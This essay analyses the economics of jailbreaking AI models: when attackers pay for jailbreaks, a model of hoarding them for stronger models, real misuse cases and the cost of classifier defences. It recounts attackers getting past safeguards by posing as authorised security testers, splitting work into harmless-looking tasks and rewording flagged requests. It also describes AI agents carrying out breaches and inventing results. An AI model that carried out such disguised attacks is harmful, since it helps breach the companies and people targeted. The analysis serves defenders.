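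A jailbreak's value to an attacker also depends on what they could have done without it. Anthropic's draft severity scale uses the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would score zero, because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw. Attackers will therefore pay more to jailbreak a stronger model only if it does something they can't get more cheaply elsewhere. Anthropic thinks Claude Mythos 5 meets this condition, and wrote in June that its hacking skills make it "uniquely attractive" to people planning cyberattacks.

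### Attackers who ignored weaker models

The same model can be worth very different amounts to different attackers. A novice may gain a lot from a model that knows as much as a junior programmer, while a professional hacking group gains almost nothing. For the group, v is close to zero, so finding a jailbreak isn't worth even a little effort. Once a model can do work that the group can't, or can do it much faster, v may jump. The group may also have more valuable targets than the novice and know how to use what the model produces.

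*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a July 2026 essay, argues that many competent attackers are waiting for models to become useful to them. These attackers already have relevant skills, such as experience in cybersecurity or in building software around language models, and could produce much stronger attacks than the public has seen. So as models improve, existing attackers have reason to spend more, and attackers with more skill may join them. The newcomers might also need less money to succeed, since an expert in FAR.AI's tests needed far fewer attempts than a random search to find a universal jailbreak for the weaker models.

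Anthropic's severity scale reserves its highest capability-gain score for jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or significantly speed up experts. Davies expects attacks to become more complex wherever there are dedicated adversaries.

Some evidence contradicts this expectation. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations* (2025) found that real users' jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. The attempts also did not become more complex over time, while the models' answers became less toxic. The study concludes that the limits of human ingenuity constrain attackers and that the usual account of an escalating arms race is wrong.

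That is good evidence about ordinary users in the years before mid-2025. It is weaker evidence about professionals, who may not have had a reason to start by then and would try to keep their conversations out of researchers' datasets. Automated searches also depend less on human ingenuity. Still, if nobody sees sophisticated attacks, skilled groups may be waiting, or there may be very few such groups.

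### Using a jailbreak now or saving it

An attacker who has found a jailbreak must also decide when to use it. Using it may expose it to the developer. Saving it is risky too, because someone else may report the same jailbreak or the developer may block it by accident while improving its safeguards. But if the jailbreak still works later, the attacker can use it on a more capable model.

The July essay expresses this trade-off in a small mathematical model. It assumes that the chance of an unused jailbreak still working after Δ months is:

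2^(−Δ/h)

where h is the jailbreak half-life in months. After one half-life the chance is 50%, and after two it is 25%.

The essay then assumes that a working jailbreak's value grows as:

1 + Δ/τ

where τ is the time in which model capabilities double. A jailbreak worth $100 today would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. Capability doubles each time, but the value rises by the same $100.

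Multiplying the two gives the expected value of waiting. Each month of waiting adds 1/τ to the value of a working jailbreak, but it also brings a risk of losing everything the jailbreak is worth by then. That potential loss grows as the value builds up, so at some point further waiting stops paying. The best delay is:

max(0, h/ln 2 − τ)

The jailbreak's average lifetime is h/ln 2, so the attacker should wait for that lifetime minus one capability doubling time. If the average lifetime is shorter than the doubling time, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately.

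For τ, the essay uses 4.3 months. This comes from METR, an independent organisation that tracks how long a task AI models can complete, measured by the time the task would take a person. At that rate, saving a jailbreak pays only if its half-life is longer than about 3 months. The formula gives these results:

| Jailbreak half-life | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value, compared with using it now |
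|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 times |

With a half-life of six months, the attacker gains only about 20% on average by waiting and has a 40% chance of ending up with nothing, so many people would take the certain payoff. The incentive to wait is much stronger if the half-life is two years.

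If attackers do behave this way, developers may overestimate their safeguards, because they see only the attacks that people are willing to reveal. Writing about secret software exploits in *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) similarly warned defenders against judging their vulnerability by what they see in calm periods, since an attacker may be saving an exploit for a crisis.

In their model, an attacker can also use an exploit more than once, which isn't possible in the July essay's model. Persistence is the chance that an unused exploit still works a year later, and stealth is the chance that an exploit still works after the attacker uses it. Each year the attacker learns how much is at stake and decides whether to use the exploit or keep it.

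In one example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and the exploit's persistence is 80%. If its stealth is only 10%, the attacker does best by waiting until the stakes are at least 3. If its stealth is also 80%, using the exploit doesn't make it more likely to fail, so the attacker should use it every year.

Using a jailbreak on a hosted model is likely to expose the jailbreak, because the developer can monitor every request. On its own, that favours saving it for something important. But if the developer monitors too poorly to notice the jailbreak, an attacker can use it now and try it again on the next model.

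### A repair target for developers

Developers can treat the three-month threshold as a rough target. If jailbreaks typically stop working sooner than that, attackers have no reason to save them under the July essay's model. Faster progress would make the target harder to meet. If capabilities doubled every two months, the threshold would fall to about six weeks.

The relevant half-life is that of a jailbreak nobody has used or reported, so a developer can very quickly fix the jailbreaks it hears about and still miss the target. For example, Anthropic had a new classifier ready less than three weeks after the US government restricted Fable 5 over Amazon's report, but a developer gets no report of a jailbreak that someone is saving. To shorten the life of such a jailbreak, the developer has to find it independently or change the safeguards often enough that old methods fail.

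Having more people search for jailbreaks would help defenders. Axelrod and Iliev argue that a busy market in exploits lowers persistence, the chance that an unused exploit will still work later, because someone else is more likely to find the same flaw and sell it to the target. Owners then use their exploits sooner, and prices fall. Their argument is about commercial exploit sellers, but researchers paid by a developer to find jailbreaks should have a similar effect.

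A developer that succeeds might see more attacks at first, as attackers rush to use jailbreaks they would otherwise have saved. These attacks would target today's models rather than more dangerous later ones, although the increase would look like a failure.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The July essay assumes that misuse value grows linearly but acknowledges that it might not, and the results depend heavily on this assumption. If the value doubled with every capability doubling, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than 4.3 months would always gain by waiting longer and would never use it. An attacker whose jailbreak had a shorter half-life would use it at once. The threshold would rise from 3 months to 4.3, and the moderate delays in the table would disappear.

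The value might instead level off after one doubling in a harm area where the attacker's main obstacle soon becomes something a model can't supply, such as laboratory equipment. Attackers would then have no reason to wait longer than 4.3 months. With a half-life of 12 months, the best delay would fall from 13 months to 4.3, and the expected gain from waiting from 90% to 56%.

Free alternatives could remove the reason to wait even if frontier models keep becoming more valuable to attackers. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models are less than a year behind closed ones. If that gap holds and value grows linearly, the frontier model's advantage over the free one stays constant. An attacker who could use either would gain no more from jailbreaking a frontier model next year than today, so waiting would only add risk. The argument for waiting is strongest when an attacker expects a new model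 to do something that no freely available model will be able to do for a while.

Many attackers may be too impatient to wait, even when waiting would benefit them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) observes that criminals, and some states and terrorists, often want results as soon as possible. They may also worry that someone else will find the same technique and use it first. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, attackers whose stakes are constant, such as criminals who sell stolen credit card details, should use an exploit as soon as possible and for as long as it works.

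The July essay doesn't account for impatience. If an attacker with a six-month half-life valued money 10% less for each month of delay, the best wait would shrink from over four months to about a week. A state intelligence agency might be more patient. The essay considers it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are already stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence.

Saving a jailbreak also makes sense only if it is likely to work on future models. The evidence on this is mixed. The public DeepSeek jailbreak and the strongest ones in Chang and colleagues' experiment largely carried over to other models, but in neither case had a developer rebuilt its classifiers in between. The July essay notes that its model assumes developers strengthen their safeguards after discovering attacks, which some don't.

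The smooth survival curve is also a simplification. A jailbreak's chance of working probably drops sharply when a developer replaces a model or retrains a classifier, and changes little in between. The attacker may not know that the jailbreak has stopped working, because testing it means sending the developer the request the attacker wanted to keep secret.

The largest gap is that nobody has published a measured half-life for secret jailbreaks. Without one, the model can show when hoarding would be worthwhile but not whether attackers are hoarding. Similar models of cyberweapons have the same problem. Paulson and Griffin's *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* responded to Axelrod and Iliev with a model that has fewer hard-to-measure quantities.

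### How long software flaws stay secret

The closest available data concern zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a study by the research organisation RAND, examined 207 exploits and the vulnerabilities they used. The data came from a private research group and covered 2002 to 2016.

On average, a vulnerability stayed secret for 6.9 years after the group found it. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders independently found and disclosed 5.7% of the group's secret vulnerabilities.

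If jailbreaks lasted as long, attackers following the July essay's formula would save them for about six and a half years. Jailbreaks almost certainly don't last as long. In six and a half years a developer will replace its models many times, whereas old software can stay in use for decades. The developer can also change a hosted model for everyone at once, while software makers have to wait for their users to install updates. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites research showing that it can take over six months for 90% of vulnerable systems to get a patch. Many people also look for jailbreaks, including thousands in public contests, which makes independent discovery more likely.

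However, Anthropic notes that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. A programmer can often fix the faulty code, but blocking one jailbreak may leave close variants working. Jailbreaks could therefore last longer than the pace of model releases suggests, particularly if they exploit a general weakness.

The software data also suggest that using an exploit can shorten its life. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average of 312 days for zero-day attacks in active use, roughly an eighth of the average lifetime in Ablon's data. The two figures come from different samples, and the 312-day average covers only detected attacks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that researchers measuring jailbreak half-lives should count used and unused jailbreaks separately.

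They should also expect the answers to vary widely. Ablon cautions that the RAND results apply only to similar collections of vulnerabilities. In a later RAND report meant to help with cost estimates, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues still stress how uncertain these lifespans are.

### Why spending might not rise

The break-even condition limits what an attacker can justify spending. Actual spending may stay far below that limit, because an attacker who already has a jailbreak that works well enough has little reason to buy or develop another. A new jailbreak is then worth it only if the extra gain over the old one exceeds the cost of the new one.

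Allodi and colleagues found this pattern in software attacks. They argue that developing an exploit has a high upfront cost, so attackers who target large numbers of people put off developing new ones until the old ones are no longer profitable. They tested the idea on about two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec. Attackers mostly reused the same exploits, and even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% relied on the same ones. Attackers rarely used a second exploit against the same version of a program. The one clear exception was a second exploit for Internet Explorer, which cost almost nothing to make because it was little more than a copy of the first.

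The results fit the theory, but the statistical model explained only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines each attack hit. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that the same pattern could arise if very few people had the skill to write exploits. The findings also cover only mass attackers, not the specialised groups that pursue a few valuable targets and are more like the skilled newcomers predicted in the July essay. For ordinary criminals, though, the study suggests that spending on new jailbreaks will rise mainly when developers block the old ones.

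A long search can also get an attacker caught. The developer may suspend their accounts, pass evidence to the police or learn enough from the failed attempts to block the method. If each attempt had a one in a thousand chance of exposing the attacker, the chance of exposure over 1,000 attempts would be 63%. An attacker who expects this should add the likely loss to C. That loss may seem very high to a person with a career and a fixed address, but negligible to a group working from a country with friendly authorities.

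Strong safeguards may deter some attackers altogether. The attacker in the second row of the first table, for example, could justify spending $14,000. They would pay the extra if the cost of a jailbreak rose from $5,000 to $10,000, but would spend nothing if it rose to $15,000. By the same logic, they shouldn't start a random search against Claude Fable 5, because Timm and colleagues put its expected cost at $14,200 or more. A real attacker wouldn't know the cost in advance and might give up after spending a few thousand dollars on failed attempts.

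The same safeguard may not deter a state agency for which a successful attack is worth millions of dollars. As models improve, more attackers may find a $15,000 search worth paying for. To keep deterring them, a developer has to keep raising the cost of finding a jailbreak or reduce what attackers gain from each one.

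## What real attackers have done and when they choose weaker models

If more capable models lead attackers to work harder on jailbreaks, records of real misuse should show some of that work, but so far they show little. The attackers whose methods are public mostly got past safeguards with simple pretences or used models with almost no safeguards. But the records are limited, especially for the skilled attackers the prediction is mainly about.

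### A hacker who claimed to have permission

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes the most detailed record of a real attacker, a criminal who ran the AI agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on a server he had broken into. The server's owner noticed, copied the attacker's files and gave them to the research group OALABS, which recovered more than 1,000 sessions, including his prompts and the models' reasoning.

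The attacker breached at least 14 companies, usually by telling the agents he was doing authorised security testing or research. The agents flagged only ten policy violations across all the sessions, mostly when he asked how to make money from stolen data. He got around most of these flags by rewording the request. The logs don't show whether he made any money.

His excuse worked on such a wide range of hacking requests that it came close to a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse, and it took him almost no effort. The excuse worked because real security testers make the same requests. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that the models were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both from late 2025. Anthropic has since made its safety margin much wider, so the excuse may work less often on its newer models.

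Complete logs are much better evidence than an attacker's memory or a company's summary, but these cover only one man, who also asked Claude to edit a CV with his full name on it. More careful attackers are less likely to leave such a record.

### Espionage with a commercial model

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more serious case, in which a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The attackers had put real effort into automating the campaign, and Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of key decisions. To get past the safeguards, the attackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks and posed as a security firm testing defences, much as the lone hacker later did.

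This is the public case closest to the predicted one, in which a skilled group invests in attacking a leading model. But Anthropic didn't report how long the group spent on the jailbreak, so we can't tell whether that effort was rising. The gains were also uneven, because Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, and the attackers had to check its results.

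Anthropic was well placed to know what happened because it had the account records, but outsiders couldn't check its claims. The company also had an interest in showing that its model was powerful and its monitoring worked. It sees only misuse of its own models. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose other models to avoid being watched, so Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers do.

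### Ordinary cybercriminals

Most criminals seem to have invested much less. Particle.news' *Major Study Finds Generative AI Has Yet to Transform Cybercrime* summarises an analysis of 97,895 underground forum threads by researchers at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde. They found that criminals used AI mostly in low-skill, high-volume schemes such as spam and romance scams. The chatbots' safety rules limited harmful answers, and most jailbreaks soon stopped working. Under the break-even condition in the previous section, people who gain little from each task and can reuse a jailbreak only briefly shouldn't spend much to find one.

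Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal used Claude Code to extort 17 organisations. The forum researchers saw no such pattern across the wider underground, according to CoinGeek's *AI tools used for spam not cybercrime study*. Skilled programmers there used AI much as programmers elsewhere do. Both findings can be true because an atypical criminal can still do a lot of damage, and someone with a profitable method has good reason to keep it off forums.

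Attackers' behavior may be changing. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that underground markets now sell jailbroken models and AI-powered hacking services. A seller can use one jailbreak to serve many customers, so a few suppliers could be putting a lot of effort into jailbreaks that their buyers use with almost none. But advertisements are weak evidence that the products work. The forum researchers found that the criminal AI services promoted in 2023 attracted interest but rarely produced working malware.

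Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks for hacking, but don't name the group or the model, or say how much effort the attacks took or what they achieved, so the claim adds little to the other cases.

### Boko Haram's training sessions

The best evidence of organised effort comes from terrorism. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. The former members said that both of the group's factions had dedicated AI units, and they described training by Islamic State in how to get past safeguards. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, foreign operatives taught selected commanders in person, in repeated sessions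 between 2023 and 2025.

The interviewees reported using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists jailbreaking, deceptive prompting and multiple accounts among their methods. They said AI had helped them make more powerful explosives and coordinate attacks by smaller units. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that some also said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons.

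Sending trainers abroad takes substantial effort, but it lets many people use a jailbreak that only a few had to find. Supporters of extremist groups similarly share prompts online and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, according to an analysis cited by DW. But the training began in 2023, when models were far weaker, so it wasn't a response to today's frontier models. The reports also don't say how many hours the trainers spent finding jailbreaks, or whether any of these were universal.

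Juelich's interviews give a rare view from inside such a group, but they are recollections, and former members may exaggerate what AI did or credit it with skills they learned elsewhere. Juelich doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. The interviews took place in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), so much of what the interviewees described probably involved models with weaker safeguards than the best-defended ones now have.

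### Cheap models and resold access

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers used hacking frameworks built for authorised testing, in which AI agents look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that attackers combined these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The damage ranged from outages to compromised systems.

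None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Even attackers with large budgets seem to use these tools. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports an FBI warning that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent framework. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that his firm was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. He said older open models such as DeepSeek's worked well enough for many of these groups and had safeguards that were easy to overcome. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

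This suggests that many attackers avoid strong safeguards instead of breaking them, though they may also choose open models because these are cheaper and leave no record with a developer. If a reseller passes requests to a hosted frontier model, the model's safety training and classifiers still apply, so the buyer mainly avoids identity checks and the risk of losing their own account. Neither CyberScoop nor Martin says how many of the attackers used open models and how many bought access, so it isn't clear how often they were trying to avoid safeguards.

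### When breaking the best model is worth it

The break-even condition in the previous section left out this alternative. An attacker who can use a weaker model should pay to break the best one only if:

C < V<sub>best</sub> − (V<sub>weak</sub> − C<sub>weak</sub>)

C is the cost of jailbreaking the best model, and C<sub>weak</sub> is the cost of getting the weaker model to work, including any jailbreak it needs. Each V is the total value the attacker would get from a model after any jailbreak tax. The bracketed term is what the attacker would earn by settling for the weaker model. The numbers in this table are invented.

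| | Narrow capability gap | Wide capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Value from the best model | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Value from the weaker model | $45,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of using the weaker model | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Most worth spending to break the best model | $6,000 | $31,000 |

If the best model is worth $50,000 to an attacker, a $15,000 search would pay off only if the gap between that model and the weaker one were wide. If the gap were narrow, the attacker would still attack, but would use the weaker model and make $44,000.

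The last row also shows a limit on what a single developer can achieve. The attacker would get $50,000 from the best model if it had no safeguards. Perfect safeguards would make the attacker switch to a weaker model and get $6,000 less in the narrow case or $31,000 less in the wide one. Once jailbreaking the best model costs more than that difference, making it harder to break has no further effect on this attacker.

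More capable models lead attackers to put more effort into jailbreaks only if the best model stays ahead of what attackers can get elsewhere. If all models improve equally, including the free ones, attackers may do more harm without putting any more effort into jailbreaks.

### How far behind open models are

In mid-2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of earlier closed models. On 70 tasks testing specific skills, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. For most of 2025, UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months between open-weight and closed models.

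An attacker who uses a model a few months behind loses more when models are improving faster. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.3 months, as assumed in the previous section, an open model that lags by four to seven months would handle tasks about a third to a half as long as frontier models can. This conversion is rough because the doubling time doesn't come from UK AISI's hacking tests.

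The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50. An attacker who needed to do only such tasks would have reason to choose DeepSeek even if Opus had no safeguards. UK AISI also reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the open models.

Uren concludes that ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model, and that governments should put less weight on safeguards and more on securing computer systems. For the attacks the NCSC describes, he has a good case. Nearly all of them exploited weaknesses that standard security practice would have prevented, and stronger safeguards on Claude or GPT wouldn't have stopped someone using DeepSeek.

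But the gap may be much wider for harder work. UK AISI's comparison showed open models matching closed ones released up to February 2026. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had recorded, and it says its results don't predict whether open models will repeat them. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved the institute's hardest hacking range, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw. An attacker who needs that level of skill may have no good substitute for now, so the best models could be worth jailbreaking even if it takes a lot of effort.

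UK AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Defenders lose that time if an attacker breaks the leading models' safeguards on the first day.

### The weakest provider

Attackers can also switch between hosted models. If several are good enough for a task, the attacker needs to jailbreak only the one that costs least to break, which Timm and colleagues describe as shopping around. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest of the four models to jailbreak in their tests, so doubling the cost for Claude Fable 5 would make no difference to an attacker who is satisfied with Grok. If Grok's developer raised its cost for chemical weapons questions from $102 to $10,000, the attacker would pay $307 to jailbreak Gemini 3.1 Pro instead. Grok and Gemini would both have to become more expensive to jailbreak before the attacker faced a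 much higher cost, and open-weight models might still be cheaper.

Boko Haram's use of six companies' products could be shopping around, though many ordinary people also use several chatbots. Whether switching models helps an attacker also depends on the harm area. The same search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, so switching among them wouldn't have helped an attacker who relied on that search. UK AISI's measurements of the open-weight gap cover only hacking, so they don't show how much an attacker would lose by using an open model for biology.

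### Attacks that leave no public record

Public cases underrepresent skilled attacks, which are harder to detect. For example, if investigators noticed 60 of 100 crude attacks but only 5 of 100 skilled ones, they might conclude that skilled attacks make up about 8% of the total, when they really make up half. The same bias affects the evidence from the NCSC, which notes that current hacking frameworks are noisy and easy to detect and that future ones may be stealthier.

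Even when someone notices an attack, they may not learn how the attacker got help from a model. Developers have no logs for an open-weight model running on an attacker's computer. Victims can see what happened to their systems but may not know which model the attacker used or what it took to get past the safeguards. Some of what researchers know also stays secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic and OpenAI bind bounty programme participants to confidentiality, and that Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed.

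A jailbreak that an attacker is saving for a more capable model leaves no trace. So the lack of public cases involving jailbreaks that take a lot of effort to develop could mean that attackers are satisfied with weaker models, that they are waiting, or that nobody has caught them. The release of a model far more capable than the free alternatives could help distinguish these explanations. If attackers had been satisfied with weaker models, they should start searching for new jailbreaks once those models fall too far behind. If they had been saving jailbreaks, methods that already worked on older models should appear soon after the release. Either pattern would be visible only if the developer detected the attacks and published what it found.

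## What defences cost and how much defence is enough

Developers have to decide how much to spend on defence without knowing how hard attackers are trying to get past it, because attackers leave few public traces. The spending includes computing time for classifiers, staff, and outside testers, and defences also frustrate users when they refuse harmless requests. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures, mainly for its Constitutional Classifiers, which it introduced in January 2025 and made much cheaper a year later.

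### How Constitutional Classifiers work

A classifier learns from examples, but developers have few real conversations about making nerve agents to train it on, so Sharma and colleagues generated their own examples. They began with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what the model may and may not help with. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow the model to explain the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones.

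The researchers then had a language model without refusal training write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They translated and paraphrased these examples, combined them with known jailbreaks, and had a model generate further attacks. They also added harmless requests from contractors to train the classifiers to recognise ordinary use. Finally, they trained one classifier for requests and another for answers.

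If a new danger emerges, the developer can edit the rules and generate new training data. Without the list of permitted topics, the classifiers would block many more harmless requests.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They estimate that the attackers spent about 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. But the system that withstood this effort was a strict prototype with a much higher refusal rate than later versions. The researchers also tested a more lenient version, but only with automated attacks. That version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. So the 2025 paper doesn't show that the more lenient version could withstand thousands of hours of human attack. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later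 acknowledged that participants in a bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak against this first generation.

### What made the 2026 version cheaper

Cunningham and colleagues first built an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request. It cost 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers but was harder to beat. Testers found four jailbreaks that got the older system to answer every question, after an average of 27 hours each. They found only one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

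The savings came from running the larger classifier less often. In the next design, a model about a third of its size screened every exchange and passed on only the suspicious ones, roughly 10% of traffic. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the compute required by a factor of 5.4. The small model accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it still ran on all traffic.

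The final design replaced it with a linear probe on the main model's activations. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. The probe passed only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
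|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% |
| Human red-teaming | About 4,720 hours, on the strict prototype | About 1,736 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks found in that test | None | None |

The final system reduces compute about 29-fold compared with the older pair of classifiers. The headline 40-fold reduction is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses more compute than that pair.

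The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues also tested the older design with its thresholds set the same way as the newer classifiers', and it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Most of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% therefore seems to have come from something other than the new design, perhaps better tuning. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

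The evidence that the final system is more robust is also weaker than it looks. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on it, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older system. At the older system's rate, they would have found about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

### OpenAI's and Google's filters

OpenAI has also used two stages. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous topic such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then assesses the content. Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first stage screens for topics, while Anthropic's screens for jailbreak attempts.

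With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations. For GPT-6 Astra, it put more work into the model's own refusals and into monitoring that can connect several conversations. OpenAI gives no figures for computing overhead or false refusals comparable to Anthropic's, but it warns that the checks may stop legitimate work, including work that doesn't appear related to cybersecurity.

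Google relies heavily on probes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that checking every request with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost. They instead trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The system accepts the probe's result when the score is very low or very high, and uses a language model only for scores in between. In their tests, this combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

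Google has since deployed probes in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. Probes therefore give useful protection against ordinary misuse for little compute, but there is less evidence that they stop someone searching for a universal jailbreak.

Newer probes may do better. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe one that keeps a running memory of the conversation. It slowed the output of a model from their company, Reflection AI, by only 0.6%, but needed an extra graphics processor. When they replayed attacks from Gray Swan's testing, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, though attackers in a replay can't respond to the new defence. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages at a setting that flagged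 up to 5% of benign conversations. Those conversations were deliberately difficult, so the 5% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%.

### Why a low false-refusal rate still affects many users

If a million people each send 100 harmless requests a month, a classifier that blocks 0.05% of them will block 50,000 requests. If those blocks fall at random, about 5% of users will have at least one request blocked that month. At the 2025 version's rate of 0.38%, 32% would.

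Most blocked requests will also be harmless, even if the classifier is very good. Suppose the same traffic includes 1,000 harmful requests and the classifier catches 950 of them. It then blocks 50,950 requests, of which 50,000, or about 98%, are harmless. A developer that suspended every account with a blocked request would mostly punish innocent people, so it needs further evidence before acting.

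The classifiers' mistakes fall mainly on people whose work resembles misuse, so a virologist may find the model unusable even if a novelist never notices them. The effect can be large. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent testing that triggered its safeguards. The questions are harmless, but many concern biology and chemistry.

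### What the safety margin buys

Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin. This also stops some disguised harmful requests, because a jailbreak often makes a harmful request look only somewhat less harmful.

A hypothetical classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and blocks anything above 60. A harmful request scores 75, but a jailbreak lowers its score to 55, so it gets through. If the developer lowers the threshold to 40, the classifier blocks the disguised request, and the attacker has to reduce the original score by at least 35 points instead of 15. The classifier also blocks every harmless request that scores between 40 and 60.

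For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which security professionals also do. The margin mostly affects low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these but still blocks a large fraction. It aims to allow benign uses, such as debugging, but blocks some by mistake.

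A block inconveniences the user less if another model can answer. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the system passes it to a weaker Claude model and tells the user. SecurityWeek reported early data showing that at most 5% of sessions triggered this fallback. At launch, however, even some harmless questions triggered it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that "What is protein?" was enough. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted.

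Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, this cut the number of biology requests redirected to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still redirected, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

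Better classifiers can therefore shrink the margin, but it has to grow again as models become more capable. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though more than the less capable Opus 5.

### Staff, testers and bounties

In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams. It didn't say how many people that was. Anthropic gave up whatever they would otherwise have built, and new arrivals need time to learn the work. The sudden doubling also suggests that the regular team was too small for the model Anthropic was about to release, or that the company had underestimated how much work the safeguards would take.

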